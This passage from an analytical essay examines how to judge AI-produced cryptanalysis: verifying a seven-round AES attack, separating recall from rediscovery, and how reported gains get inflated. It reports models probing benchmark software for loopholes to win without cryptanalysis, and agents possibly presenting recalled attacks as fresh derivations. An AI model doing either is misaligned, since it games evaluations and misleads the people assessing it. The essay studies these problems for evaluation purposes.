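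The collision does not prove that the shortcut takes 2^49.5 time or that it would work a second time. Those claims rest on the analysis and the code. For the AES hash functions, the collision is also weaker evidence that a shortcut exists, because a generic collision search on 128-bit outputs takes only 2^64 time, which is an enormous amount of computation but possible. The running time on an ordinary laptop is better evidence for those functions than the collision itself.

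Such checks also depend on someone enforcing the target's rules. Two of the 13 results are preimages for versions of Keccak with constants outside the range the contest allows. They are real preimages, but for slightly different functions, and Liu and colleagues mark them separately. The team had assigned reviewing agents to look for such departures from the specification, and those agents drew the distinction.

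### Checking an attack that nobody can run

The AES attack requires far too many resources to run, so Nasr and Carlini tested its parts separately. Like its predecessor, the attack compares short summaries of encrypted data with an enormous precomputed table. Each test removed a different reason to doubt that this would work.

Their most complete test used a miniature AES with seven rounds and a 24-bit key. The full attack recovered all eight random keys they tried, in 45 to 134 seconds each. Brute force would be much faster on a cipher this small, since an ordinary computer could try all 2^24 keys in about a second, while building the attack's table alone took 77 minutes on 32 processor cores. But the run shows that the parts of the attack work together. It also needed 64 times fewer table lookups than the 2013 method, as the theory predicts for a cipher with 6-bit pieces. For the real AES,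 which has 8-bit pieces, the predicted factor is 256.

They then ran the attack on the real seven-round AES-128 with two shortcuts. The program built only the table entry that should match, and it used the key to find the rare pair of messages the attack depends on. With these shortcuts, it recovered all 50 random keys tested.

That figure is the success rate when the attack has a suitable pair of messages, which the test supplied every time. Even with all the 2^105 plaintexts that the attack calls for, such a pair turns up only about 63% of the time. The analysis also predicts that one step fails for about one key in 256. The test's 50 keys were too few to check this reliably, since they had an 82% chance of including no such key, and they included none.

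Leaving out the table also leaves the rate of false matches untested. The full table has about 2^88 entries, and if wrong key guesses matched them too often, the attacker would have too many false leads to check. To test this, Nasr and Carlini took one key and tried all 4.3 billion possible values of four of its bytes. Only the correct value matched the true entry, and near misses were about as common as expected by chance.

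A computer-checked proof in the language Lean covers part of the same question. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* describes it as a check of the attack's central identity, but the theorem in the paper is about false matches. It shows that false matches are extremely rare if wrong guesses produce random-looking data and the attacker stores each summary in full. The real attack stores shortened summaries, and nobody has proved that the data look random, so the proof is correct but does not show quite what the attack needs. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that their estimate of false matches "rests on the measurements, not on the formal bound".

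In the last test, Nasr and Carlini programmed the two operations that the attack repeats most often, did the same for the 2013 attack, and timed both on one machine. Scaled up, the timings make the new attack about 360 times faster than the published 2013 attack, compared with about 840 times by their most favourable count. The speedup is smaller if the older attack gets the same programming improvements. The improvement would disappear only if the remaining estimates were off by a factor of hundreds.

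Confidence in the new attack depends partly on the 2013 one, because it collects and filters data in exactly the same way and would inherit any mistake there. The tests are also less independent than they look. The researchers designed them but had a language model run them, after a model had already supplied the attack and the arguments for its correctness. Comments from six outside cryptographers on an early draft reduce that worry somewhat. They included two of the three people who devised the 2013 attack and all three who devised the 2010 attack on which it builds.

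The evidence makes it very likely that the attack is real and at least a hundred times faster than its published predecessor. The exact exponent is less certain, so a table of records could reasonably give a range, as Nasr and Carlini do.

### The time that checking takes

The model took tens of hours to produce the core idea, and the authors took hundreds of hours, spread over nearly a month, to convince themselves it was right. They spent part of that time learning the subject, so specialists might have been faster, but few people specialize in attacks on AES, and their time is limited.

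Matthew Green had this imbalance in mind when he called verification the bottleneck. He argues that models can now produce real results but are even better at producing misleading ones that look real, so they need more human attention than before. He exempts attacks like the one on HAWK, which other people can check by running the code. He was not sure how real the speedup in the AES attack was, since it exists only on paper. Timings of the attack's main operations reduce that doubt somewhat, though they cannot replace a full run. He thinks formal proofs help less than one might hope, because an expert still has to check that the theorem states the right thing. The Lean proof for AES is a good example.

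Anthropic expects the problem to spread, and predicts that people will soon struggle to assess whether such results are valid, new and useful. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher with no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, has already organised his work around this problem. His *AI grinding* describes a workflow that he and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki formalised, in which models generate as many ideas for attacks as possible and the researchers trust none of them. He writes that the hard part is now "getting rid of bad ideas" rather than coming up with ideas.

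He takes his examples from recent papers rather than ciphers, and a reader can confirm the flaws with a little algebra. In August he examined a newly published scheme for computing on encrypted data. The noise meant to hide the secret key cancelled out for a family of permitted settings, so anyone could usually calculate the secret key from the public one. He found the flaw on the day he started. In another scheme, meant to commit a person to a hidden message, the checking rule allowed a multiplier of zero, which reduced the equation to 0 = 0 and let the person claim any message afterwards.

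The workflow suits flaws like these because a bad idea fails quickly and with little effort. It would be much slower on the AES attack, where ruling out a mistake took weeks. This is a problem for the scale because the attacks that set the margins of well-studied ciphers are mostly theoretical. The results that would lower a margin therefore take the longest to confirm, and models can propose them far faster than people can read them. Nasr and Carlini think they could have written their paper in about a tenth of the time if cryptographers had a way to check an attack's correctness automatically without running it.

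## Telling discovery from recall

A model that attacks five rounds of AES may have worked out the attack or recalled it from its training data. Researchers call the presence of a test's answers in training data contamination, and cryptanalysis is highly vulnerable to it. Cryptographers publish attacks in enough detail for others to check them, and many of the papers are decades old. Surveys and databases summarize each attack in a table row with the cipher, the number of rounds and the complexity. For some schemes with no dedicated attack paper, commenters have explained the weaknesses in NIST's public comment threads.

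Fluri and colleagues found that the code for RLCE-KEM, a post-quantum candidate, includes an analysis tool that prints a message naming an attack that can break the scheme. GLM-5.2's search of the files returned that line, but the model passed over it.

Models can memorise benchmarks word for word. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four base models (models not yet fine-tuned) on 20 public benchmarks. After answering one question, some of the models went on to write out other questions from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt, along with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval with their official solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. If models differ as much in how well they remember old attacks, comparing their scores on those attacks could be badly misleading.

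### What the published record can separate

A model can recall a published attack or rediscover one by analysing the scheme. It can also adapt a known technique to a cipher or variant that nobody has used it on, or find an attack that depends on a new idea.

By the usual convention, no published attack reaches eight rounds of AES-128, so a model that produced one could not have copied it. The same is true of a seven-round attack that is clearly more efficient than any in print, such as Anthropic's in July 2026. An attack on five or six rounds is much weaker evidence of discovery, because a model could reach the same round count by recalling a published attack or by rediscovering one.

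When an attack beats the published record, the number of rounds broken does not distinguish an adaptation from a new idea. Nasr and Carlini's attack combines a new idea with much of the 2013 attack, and a reader has to compare the two papers to see how much of the model's work came from the earlier one.

This test also assumes that the record is complete. In mathematics, an AI-driven screening addressed 13 supposedly open Erdős problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that eight already had solutions in the literature, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concedes that nobody can rule out an earlier solution. The risk of missing an earlier result is probably small for AES, since its few specialists know the literature and several commented on a draft of the July paper. The risk is larger for an obscure scheme such as SpoC, where Fluri and colleagues can say only that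 they know of no earlier report of the flaw.

The strictest policy would be to give no credit for anything a model could have copied. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes such a score, marking every leaked example as wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base has the best ordinary score of the four models tested but the worst score under this rule. In cryptanalysis, the equivalent would be to count only results that beat the record. Every model would then score close to zero on Tier 1, where all the attacks are public. This would eliminate the problem of recall, but also discard every genuine rediscovery and most of what currently distinguishes the models.

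### Reading the models' traces

Fluri and colleagues tried to separate recall from rediscovery by reading the traces, the records of what each model wrote and did. About 78% of each model's Tier 1 wins exploited the scheme's design rather than a bug in its program. These were not easy wins that relied on bugs, but they could still reflect recall, because a model can remember a design flaw as easily as a bug.

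Sometimes the recall is obvious. FEAL-4 is an old cipher that textbooks use to teach differential cryptanalysis. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 named the classic attack soon after opening the source code. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never mentioned it and wrote the cipher as a set of equations for a general-purpose solver. Sonnet 5 recalled the attack but then used a solver, so a model that names an attack has not necessarily used it.

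Opus 4.8 identified RLCE-KEM, named the published attack on it and rebuilt that attack in about 100 minutes. This was recall, but it still took considerable skill, since Mythos 5 ran out of time on the same task.

Across Tier 1, the Claude models named known attacks far more often than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2 did. They may recall more of the literature, or they may just write down more of what they recall.

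The benchmark's instructions make the traces harder to interpret because they tell the agent to work from first principles and not to try to recall a solution from training. On the scheme TRIAD, Mythos 5 wrote that "it was broken, known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". On two other schemes it wrote that it "shouldn't recall the known attack but should analyze the code". Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may lead agents to present recalled attacks as derivations, which would inflate the number of apparent rediscoveries. Asking the agents to declare anything they remembered would probably have produced more useful traces.

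There is good evidence that such instructions don't work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to forecast events that had already happened, using only what people knew before 2023. The models did much better on events that predated the end of their training than on later ones, and the instruction closed 48% of this gap. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem either. Almost 99% of the reasoning traces from models trained specifically to reason contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others.

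A vague memory is enough to improve a yes-or-no forecast, but a cryptanalytic attack has to work when it is run. Even so, vaguely remembering where a scheme is weak could save a model most of its search, and the trace might not show that the model had remembered anything.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open-weight models often settled on an answer at a different point from where it appeared in their written reasoning. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on the answer and kept writing. A trace can therefore show that a model recalled an attack, but a trace without any sign of recall is only weak evidence that the model rediscovered it.

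A model can also look up the answer while it works. The benchmark's agents had unrestricted internet access so that they could install software, but their instructions prohibited searching for the target or attacks on it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) rejects such instructions as a control because they depend on the tested system's compliance. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how even ordinary searches can lead an agent to the article from which a question was made. Fluri and colleagues checked the logs afterwards and found no prohibited searches. That check is more reliable than an audit for recall, because recalling an answer leaves no such record.

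### Supplying the published attack

If recall of published attacks explains the Tier 1 scores, giving every model the attack should help the models that don't remember it. Fluri and colleagues reran Tier 1 with the attack paper or the relevant NIST comment thread in the agent's folder.

| Model | Without the paper | With the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 of 49 | 40 of 49 |
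| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 of 49 | 44 of 49 |

Opus 4.8 gained the most because the paper helped it avoid needlessly hard targets. The other two models had mostly failed at finishing their programs, and the paper helped little with that. When a model could break a scheme with or without the paper, it was about 1.5 times as fast with the paper.

Sonnet 5 did worse on pqsigrm, a post-quantum signature scheme, when it had the paper. It tried to reproduce the published key recovery, which needs about 4,000 queries, and did not finish. Without the paper, it had found a way to forge signatures in seconds.

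Fluri and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on Tier 1 is implementing an attack rather than knowing it. The failures support this, since models given the papers identified the right attacks on SIKE and RLCE-KEM but could not complete them. The small gains are harder to interpret because the experiment measures only what the papers add to what a model already remembers. A model that remembered the attacks would gain little from reading them again, so we would also expect a rise of two or three schemes if contamination were severe.

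In this experiment, the agents never opened the paper for close to half of the schemes they broke. Sonnet 5 came across the paper while working on Qameleon, decided it was a leaked solution, and broke the scheme from the source code alone. A cleaner version of the experiment would tell the agents that they were allowed to use the paper.

### The AIMer control

The most direct test of rediscovery uses an attack that the models could not have read. AIMer, a signature scheme, was among the winners of South Korea's post-quantum competition. *Magic Pot* (Biryukov, García Fernández and Udovenko, 2026) showed that AIM2, the function at AIMer's core, is weaker than its designers claimed. The preprint archive received the paper on 8 May 2026. The tested models' disclosed training cutoffs were all in January 2026 or earlier.

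The attack is practical only when someone misuses the scheme by keeping the same secret while changing a public value called an initialization vector, or IV. Each new IV gives the attacker more data, so Fluri and colleagues could set the difficulty by limiting the number of IVs. They used five limits and six models.

| Model | Unlimited (about 256) | 150 IVs | 25 IVs | 15 IVs | 11 IVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
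| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lost | Won | Won | Lost | Lost |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Won | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Lost | Won | Won | Lost | Lost |
| GPT-5.5 | Won | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| GLM-5.2 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

*Magic Pot* contains two attacks. The simpler one needs about 109 IVs and takes 23 minutes. The main contribution is a new algebraic method that takes under a minute with 127 IVs, about an hour with 15, and about 33 hours with 11. All six wins used elementary methods related to the simpler attack, and no model reproduced the main method at any budget.

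Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 not only rediscovered the simpler attack but also added a refinement that *Magic Pot* does not use, which reduced the requirement to about 24 IVs. Even if the models had read the paper, they could not have copied the refinement from it.

Some of the losses look like chance. Both models that won with 25 IVs lost with the unlimited budget, even though an attack that works with 25 also works with 256, because the attacker can ignore the rest. Fluri and colleagues found that models won when they wrote their own compact solver and lost when they gave the same equations to a general mathematics package. Recall hurt Opus 4.7 in its unlimited run, where it remembered the complexity of older attacks on this family of functions and abandoned an approach that worked for Opus 4.8.

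The losses with 11 IVs may not mean much either. If the benchmark's usual two-hour limit applied, the published attack would also have failed unless it ran far faster on the test machine. The budget of 15 IVs is the fairest test of whether a model could invent the main method, because the attack at that budget takes about an hour. Several models started in the right direction. GLM-5.2, the weakest model on the benchmark overall, came closest and identified the central obstacle before giving up.

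No model produced the paper's main method, which Fluri and colleagues take as further evidence that none had been trained on the paper. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because models also failed to implement the attack on SIKE when given the paper describing it. The models' stated training cutoffs are better evidence. When recall was unlikely, some models could derive and even improve a simple attack, but none found the idea that made the work a significant advance. This result covers one scheme out of 49, and Fluri and colleagues call it suggestive rather than decisive.

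### Newer attacks and older models

Fluri and colleagues think the cleanest approach is to keep adding attacks that are newer than the models' training data. But new models soon have cutoffs later than each added attack. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of research tasks made from recent biomedical papers, lists the developers' stated cutoffs for several current models. The cutoff is 18 May 2026 for GPT-6 Luna and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the training data of both may include *Magic Pot*. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April, eight days before the *Magic Pot* preprint appeared, but the preprint was a revision of a conference paper, so an earlier version must already have existed.

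*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on AI-written code, points out that with training cutoffs in mid-2026, only a few months of later material remain for testing. Few practical attacks on suitable schemes appear in so short a time.

Both publication dates and training cutoffs need checking. *BioStudyBench* dated each paper by its first appearance anywhere and dropped 95 candidates because they had earlier preprints. Developers may also use newer data in later stages of training. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives the example of Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose initial training data ends in September 2025 but whose later training data runs to May 2026. The same paper found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, although *BioStudyBench* lists cutoffs for some of these companies' models.

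Asking a model whether it knows a paper is a quick extra check, but a weak one. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system that proposes research ideas, asked five models about ten recent papers each, and none recognised any. A model that doesn't recognise a paper could still have learned its method from a talk, a code repository or another paper's summary.

Research on other sciences suggests that publication date matters. Cui (2026), in *InquiTree*, built tests from 30 neuroscience papers, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff. The sample is small, and the later papers may have been harder. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports almost no difference in a similar comparison for GPT-4.1, and warns that the earlier and later topics may differ in difficulty.

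Li and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving the same questions to models with different training cutoffs. On questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have seen most of the answers, had an average error score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, which could not. The two scored about the same on questions whose answers neither could have seen, so the gap probably came from memory rather than ability.

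Dated snapshots would allow the same comparison for ciphers. A developer would preserve a model unchanged, and testers would later run it on attacks published after its training ended, alongside a newer model whose training data might include them. They would also need attacks that neither model had seen, to tell whether the newer model did better because of recall or greater skill. The main drawback is that the test would measure an old model, since its developer may have released several better ones by the time enough new attacks have appeared.

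### Altered and newly designed ciphers

Angulo and colleagues describe five ways answers can reach a model. Keeping a test secret prevents only the most direct one, in which the test itself enters the training data. A secret task to find an attack on five-round AES would still be contaminated, because the attack papers are public.

Testers could instead alter the cipher privately, for example by changing its constants or its substitution table, so that a memorised attack would no longer work without adaptation. Programming experiments in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* support this approach. Small changes to 89 familiar tasks reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may also have been harder, which could explain some of the drop. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring and reporting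 the scores on both versions.

It is hard to change a cipher's design without changing its strength. Replacing the substitution table in AES with a random one would remove the structure that the July 2026 attack exploits, so a failure on the altered cipher would not show that the original result was recall. Alterations can also add weaknesses. When Fluri and colleagues scaled down their Tier 2 schemes, each model won eight or nine times by exploiting an accidental side effect. Cryptanalysts would therefore have to check every variant. Each variant would also stay private only until someone submitted it to a company-hosted model.

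Another approach is to try to remove the relevant knowledge from the model before testing it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained three small open-weight models to stop recalling 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, and then gave them problems that required those algorithms. Without hints, nine of the 20 were not recovered by any model. With step-by-step hints, two of the models recovered all 20 at least once, so the training had not destroyed their ability to program. These results suggest that small models depend heavily on memory for things they appear to derive. However, the method requires access to a model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for leading proprietary models, and it does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

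A newly designed cipher has no published attacks for the model to recall. The model's training data may still include techniques that work on similar designs, but applying them to a new design is a large part of a cryptanalyst's work, so rewarding that is fair. The bigger problem is that a new cipher has no record to beat. Testers could first pay a team of cryptanalysts to attack it for a few weeks, but the resulting record would be much easier to beat than the one on AES.

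## How the reported number can be inflated

Fluri and colleagues call progress on their harder tasks "hard-to-game", which is partly right. Anyone can run a practical attack on a new key, so it is very hard to pass off one that doesn't work. The earlier record is public, so it is also hard to exaggerate an improvement by understating earlier results. And since every working attack counts, no judge has to decide whether it is clever enough, unlike in mathematics, where the form of a proof can matter.

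These protections mostly establish that an attack works, and do much less to establish how much progress it represents. A report can overstate that progress even if every statement in it is true.

### Wins that do not concern the design

A win in a security game earns full credit whether it exploits the mathematics of a cipher or a mistake in the program that implements it. Fluri and colleagues therefore sorted the Tier 2 wins by cause. Some exploited a flaw in the design, and others exploited a gap in the specification that would let a programmer follow the document exactly and still write an insecure program. The rest came from bugs that contradict the specification, or from mistakes made when the scheme was weakened for the test. Fluri and colleagues treat design flaws and specification gaps as findings about the scheme, and the rest as properties of one piece of software.

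Of the 14 schemes that the models broke at full strength, only SpoC and KINDI had design flaws. Two others, LIMA and DAGS, had gaps in the specification, and the remaining ten had faulty reference code. In the hash function Twister, for example, a pointer error made the program skip parts of the message.

The table converts the published success rates into numbers of wins and shows how many wins came from cryptanalysis of the design. The cryptanalysis figures for the hard versions are approximate.

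| Model | Easy versions broken | By cryptanalysis | Hard versions broken | By cryptanalysis | Full strength broken | By a design flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 21 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 17 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 16 | 12 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50 | 38 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

Only three of the 45 full-strength wins exploited a design flaw. None of GPT-5.5's ten full-strength wins did. GPT-5.5 also broke three more easy versions than Sonnet 5, but one fewer by cryptanalysis.

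The raw scores also understate how far Mythos 5 is ahead. It broke twice as many hard versions as the next best models, but about eight times as many by cryptanalysis. Weaker models seem to depend more on bugs. Across the Claude models tested on Tier 1, the share of wins from cryptanalysis rose from just over half for Sonnet 4.5 to about four-fifths for Mythos 5.

Giving a model more time can inflate the score. When Fluri and colleagues increased Mythos 5's time per task from two hours to 16, its full-strength wins rose from 12 to 21. A company could truthfully advertise this as a 75% increase in broken schemes, but most of the nine additional wins came from defects in the code.

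Mistakes in weakening the schemes gave each model another eight or nine wins, mostly on the easy versions. One script shortened a loop in a hash function, so the program ignored the end of the message. Another reduced a parameter but left a buffer that depended on it at full size. These mistakes account for roughly one in six of GLM-5.2's Tier 2 wins and one in 14 of Mythos 5's.

Fluri and colleagues knew that some of the reference programs were faulty but left them unchanged. Correcting and rechecking every program would have taken too much work, and the corrected versions would no longer have been the ones that cryptographers had published and examined. The choice is reasonable, but somebody has to separate attacks on the design from attacks on coding errors before the score is of much use as a measure of cryptanalysis. The verifier cannot do that, so security games still need some of the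 human judgement they were meant to remove. An easy check would be to run each attack against a second program, written independently from the same specification. An attack on the design should still work, while one that relies on a coding error usually won't.

The models also looked for loopholes in the test software that would let them win without cryptanalysis. GPT-5.5 searched most aggressively, with hundreds of automated sessions per probe. According to Fluri and colleagues, the software allows no such bypass. In a less carefully built test, a successful bypass would have looked like a broken cipher in the results, so testers should read the logs of the wins as well as count them.

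### Which cost gets counted

When nobody can run an attack, the size of the improvement depends on how it is calculated. Nasr and Carlini report several figures for their attack on seven-round AES-128, and the gain over the 2013 attack ranges from zero to 9.7 bits.

| What is compared | 2013 attack | 2026 attack | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with 2^105 data, simple count | 2^99 | 2^91.4 | 7.6 |
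| Time with 2^105 data, detailed count | 2^99 | 2^89.3 | 9.7 |
| Largest cost with 2^105 data | 2^105 | 2^105 | 0 |
| Largest cost, balanced versions | 2^99 | 2^96.3 | 2.7 |
| Largest cost, balanced versions, one assumption fewer | 2^99 | 2^96.9 | 2.1 |
| Processor cycles, 2013 attack as published | 2^106.5 | 2^98.0 | 8.5 |
| Processor cycles, same optimisations for both | 2^104.8 | 2^98.0 | 6.8 |

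Both time counts use the 2013 paper's convention, which treats one AES encryption as 160 table lookups and ignores the rest of the cipher's work. Nasr and Carlini recommend the simple count to any reader who "distrusts the finer bookkeeping". The detailed count gains another two bits from optimisations whose actual computation the convention measures poorly.

Both counts exclude the 2^105 chosen plaintexts that the old and new attacks each need. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the attack's overall complexity has not improved if it is measured by the largest of time, data and memory. A message in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* calls the attack "not a big deal", partly because of the data requirement.

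Nasr and Carlini therefore describe a second version of the attack that balances data, time and memory. It needs 2^96.1 data, 2^96.3 time and 2^96.1 memory, compared with 2^97, 2^99 and 2^98 for the balanced version of the 2013 attack. All three figures are lower, but the largest falls by only 2.7 bits, a factor of about 6.5. That gain relies on an assumption about how often wrong guesses match the attacker's table by chance, and without it the gain is 2.1 bits. Scoring by the largest figure is also somewhat arbitrary, since it counts a chosen plaintext, an encryption and a block of memory as equivalent.

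The processor cycles from the timing test described earlier show how much of the gain is due to better programming. Giving the older attack the same optimisations reduces the gain from 8.5 bits to 6.8. The other 1.7 bits are a real saving, but they don't come from the new idea.

Mixing units can also distort the reported gain. Nasr and Carlini convert their 2^98.0 cycles into 2^90.4 encryptions in ordinary software, or 2^95.5 with the processor's built-in AES instructions, which are about 35 times as fast. The same conversions put the 2013 attack at about 2^99 and 2^104. Comparing the 2013 attack in one unit with theirs in the other could therefore give a gain of about 14 bits or about three, instead of the measured 8.5.

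Measuring an attack's complexity differently can also make a result look better. The time required for the 13-round attack on LEA fell by about 45 bits, but the largest resource requirement fell by about 57 bits, because the earlier attack needed even more data than time.

The estimates for HAWK vary even more. Aumasson notes that the attack lowers the estimated security of HAWK-512 from 128 bits to at most 108 and, speculatively, to as little as 81. The reduction is therefore at least 20 bits, and as much as 47 if one accepts the speculative estimate.

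The right comparison depends on the purpose. Comparing times with the data held fixed isolates the effect of a new idea, while comparing each attack's largest requirement better shows whether anyone is closer to running the attack. A report can prevent most confusion by giving the time, data and memory requirements of both attacks, with the unit and the smallest and largest defensible gains. Nasr and Carlini's paper does this, but Anthropic's announcement gives only the speedup of 200 to 800 times.

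Authors could also have a language model check their accounting for mistakes before they publish. Aumasson expects models to be good at finding errors in complexity estimates. When he asked models to check the security proofs in papers from the EUROCRYPT 2026 conference, they found problems in most of them, though a result can be true even if its proof is faulty.

### Choosing the target late

A researcher who can choose the target after seeing what works has many chances to set a record. Besides the cipher, the researcher can choose the number of rounds, attack setting, goal and minimum gain. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of beating the record on any one target. If it tries 20 independent targets, the chance that it beats at least one record is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A report that mentions only the successful target would make the model look much more capable than it is.

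The choice of attack goal can by itself change the round count. Nanyang Technological University's *Finding the Keys to the Kingdom* announces the first attack on eight rounds of AES-128 and quotes one of the researchers calling it "a quantum leap" beyond the previous seven. The attack uses a technique for finding preimages, so it applies to AES as part of a hash function and does not recover a secret key. By the usual convention, the margin is still 30%, but a reader who saw only the round count would think it had fallen to 20%.

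Choosing a cipher that few people have studied is harder to detect, because the report may describe both the attack and the earlier record accurately. Anthropic remarks that many ciphers in use have received "less scrutiny than they deserve". This is a good reason to have models examine them, but it also means that a large improvement may be due more to past neglect than to the model's ability. The 45-bit gain on LEA could be partly due to such neglect. A dated list of earlier attacks on the same number of rounds would help a reader judge. For seven-round AES-128, the list covers 26 years and several independent teams.

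The dispute over biclique attacks, which barely beat exhaustive search, shows why the minimum gain has to be fixed in advance. The same applies to small improvements on existing attacks, such as Anthropic's gains on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1, which are all below 3.3 bits. For AES, the choice between two ways of timing an encryption changes the result by five bits, so a gain of three bits means little unless both attacks are measured in the same unit. Anthropic calls its small improvements "fairly limited" and did not make them the focus of its announcement.

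The target of the AES project changed too. The early runs found nothing on five, six or seven rounds. After the model found some ideas that would help against six, the researcher redirected it to seven. Anthropic (2026) published a rewritten record of the session that produced the central idea. In that session, the model was still instructed to work on six rounds and to find a new family of attacks as fundamental as differential cryptanalysis. The published attack covers seven rounds and beat the previous best result, but it refines a family that dates from 2008. The change doesn't look like an attempt to find a flattering target, since seven rounds are harder than six and the researcher refused to let the model switch to another cipher. But readers know about it only because Anthropic published the prompts and the session record.

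The remedy is to write down the cipher, number of rounds, goal, setting, budget and minimum gain before the first run. A company that wants to keep its targets secret could publish a hash of this plan first, then release the plan with the results so that anyone can check it against the hash.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Anthropic calls the attacks on AES and HAWK "the strongest attacks we have found to date", so they are a selection from a larger set of projects. It names five other algorithms on which the model made some progress, but does not list those on which the model found nothing.

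Without a list of every project attempted, nobody can calculate the success rate or the cost per success. An attack of this quality costs $100,000 if the two main projects were the only ones of their size, but $500,000 if eight similar projects failed. It is also unclear whether the figure for AES includes the early runs in which the model gave up.

The human record is also incomplete. Aumasson writes that established ciphers have received thousands of hours of scrutiny, "most of it unsuccessful and therefore unpublished". Nobody knows how much human effort went into each published attack, so even a complete account of Anthropic's spending would not show whether the model is more efficient than human cryptanalysts.

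Leaving failed attempts unpublished also makes it harder to interpret what a model did not find. If a model finds no stronger attack on AES, for example, the significance of that result depends on how thoroughly it searched. Hundreds of varied failures would be some evidence that the cipher is strong, or at least that this model cannot break it. But if the model used most of its budget on a single idea, the result is little evidence about other approaches.

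Benchmarks account for failures better, because the task list is fixed and the success rate includes failed tasks. But allowing several attempts per task can still inflate the rate. Fluri and colleagues count a task as solved if either of two runs succeeds. Under this rule, a model that succeeds in 30% of its runs on every task would score 51%, and if any of ten runs could count, it would score 97%. They state the rule clearly, so readers can allow for it, but the success rate per run would be easier to compare with other tests.

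For open-ended research, the equivalent is a log of every project a company starts, including those it abandons, with each project's target, budget and outcome. The log would not need to reveal any methods. It would be useful only if it were complete, and outsiders would need some way to check that, because a company that sells models has a reason to leave out its failures.

### What a credible report should state

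The table lists the minimum a reader needs to know to place a result on the scale. Its entries come from Nasr and Carlini's paper and Anthropic's announcement, and "unknown" means that neither gave the information as of July 2026. LEA has many more unknown entries than AES, although the attack on LEA is much easier to test. Anthropic could fill in most of them with little effort.

The earlier record needs a date because it can change quickly. The rival improvement by Bao and colleagues reduces memory as well as time, so a system that attacks seven-round AES-128 next year will have to beat both 2026 attacks.

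| Entry | AES-128 | LEA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weakness | Design | Design, but details unpublished |
| Rounds attacked | 7 of 10, as before | 13 of 24, as before |
| Goal and setting | Key recovery with one secret key and chosen plaintexts | Key recovery; full setting unknown |
| Earlier record | 2013: 2^105 data, 2^99 time, 2^90 memory | 2^98 plaintext pairs, 2^86 time; date and memory unknown |
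| New data | 2^105 | Under 2^30; exact figure unknown |
| New time | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | Under an hour |
| New memory | About 2^89 | Unknown |
| Unit of time | Encryptions, at 160 table lookups each | Hours on a desktop computer; model unknown |
| Gain in largest cost | None with 2^105 data; 2.1 to 2.7 bits when balanced | About 57 bits, if an hour is 2^41 encryptions |
| Success rate | About 63% | Unknown; some keys are harder to recover |
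| What has been run | Parts of the attack, and all of it on a miniature cipher | The whole attack, on random keys |
| Public code | Yes | No |
| Possible recall | Beats the published record | Beats the published record |
| Choice of target | By a researcher; changed during the project | After the AES and HAWK results; chosen by whom unknown |
| Model and budget | Mythos Preview, about $100,000 | Mythos Preview; budget unknown |
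| Human help | Main prompts published | Unknown |
| Human checking | Two researchers for nearly a month | Unknown |
| Failed runs | Some early runs; number and cost unknown | Unknown |
| Other targets tried without success | Unknown | Unknown |

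## Comparison with other measures of verifiable discovery

Outsiders can also check what AI systems discover in fields other than cryptanalysis. People cite factoring records, proofs of open mathematical problems, record-breaking constructions and tests of AI engineering. Useful criteria for comparing these with the round count include whether a computer can check a result, whether progress comes in degrees, whether a human record exists, and how hard it is to score well by recalling known results. Other criteria are how much room for improvement remains, how close the work is to AI research, and how much harm a better score could do.

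### Factoring records

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. The company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge, and the largest one factored so far is the public record. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these results, the record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 16 days later. Both used AI agents. In November, Lu factored an 895-bit number, one bit short of the record.

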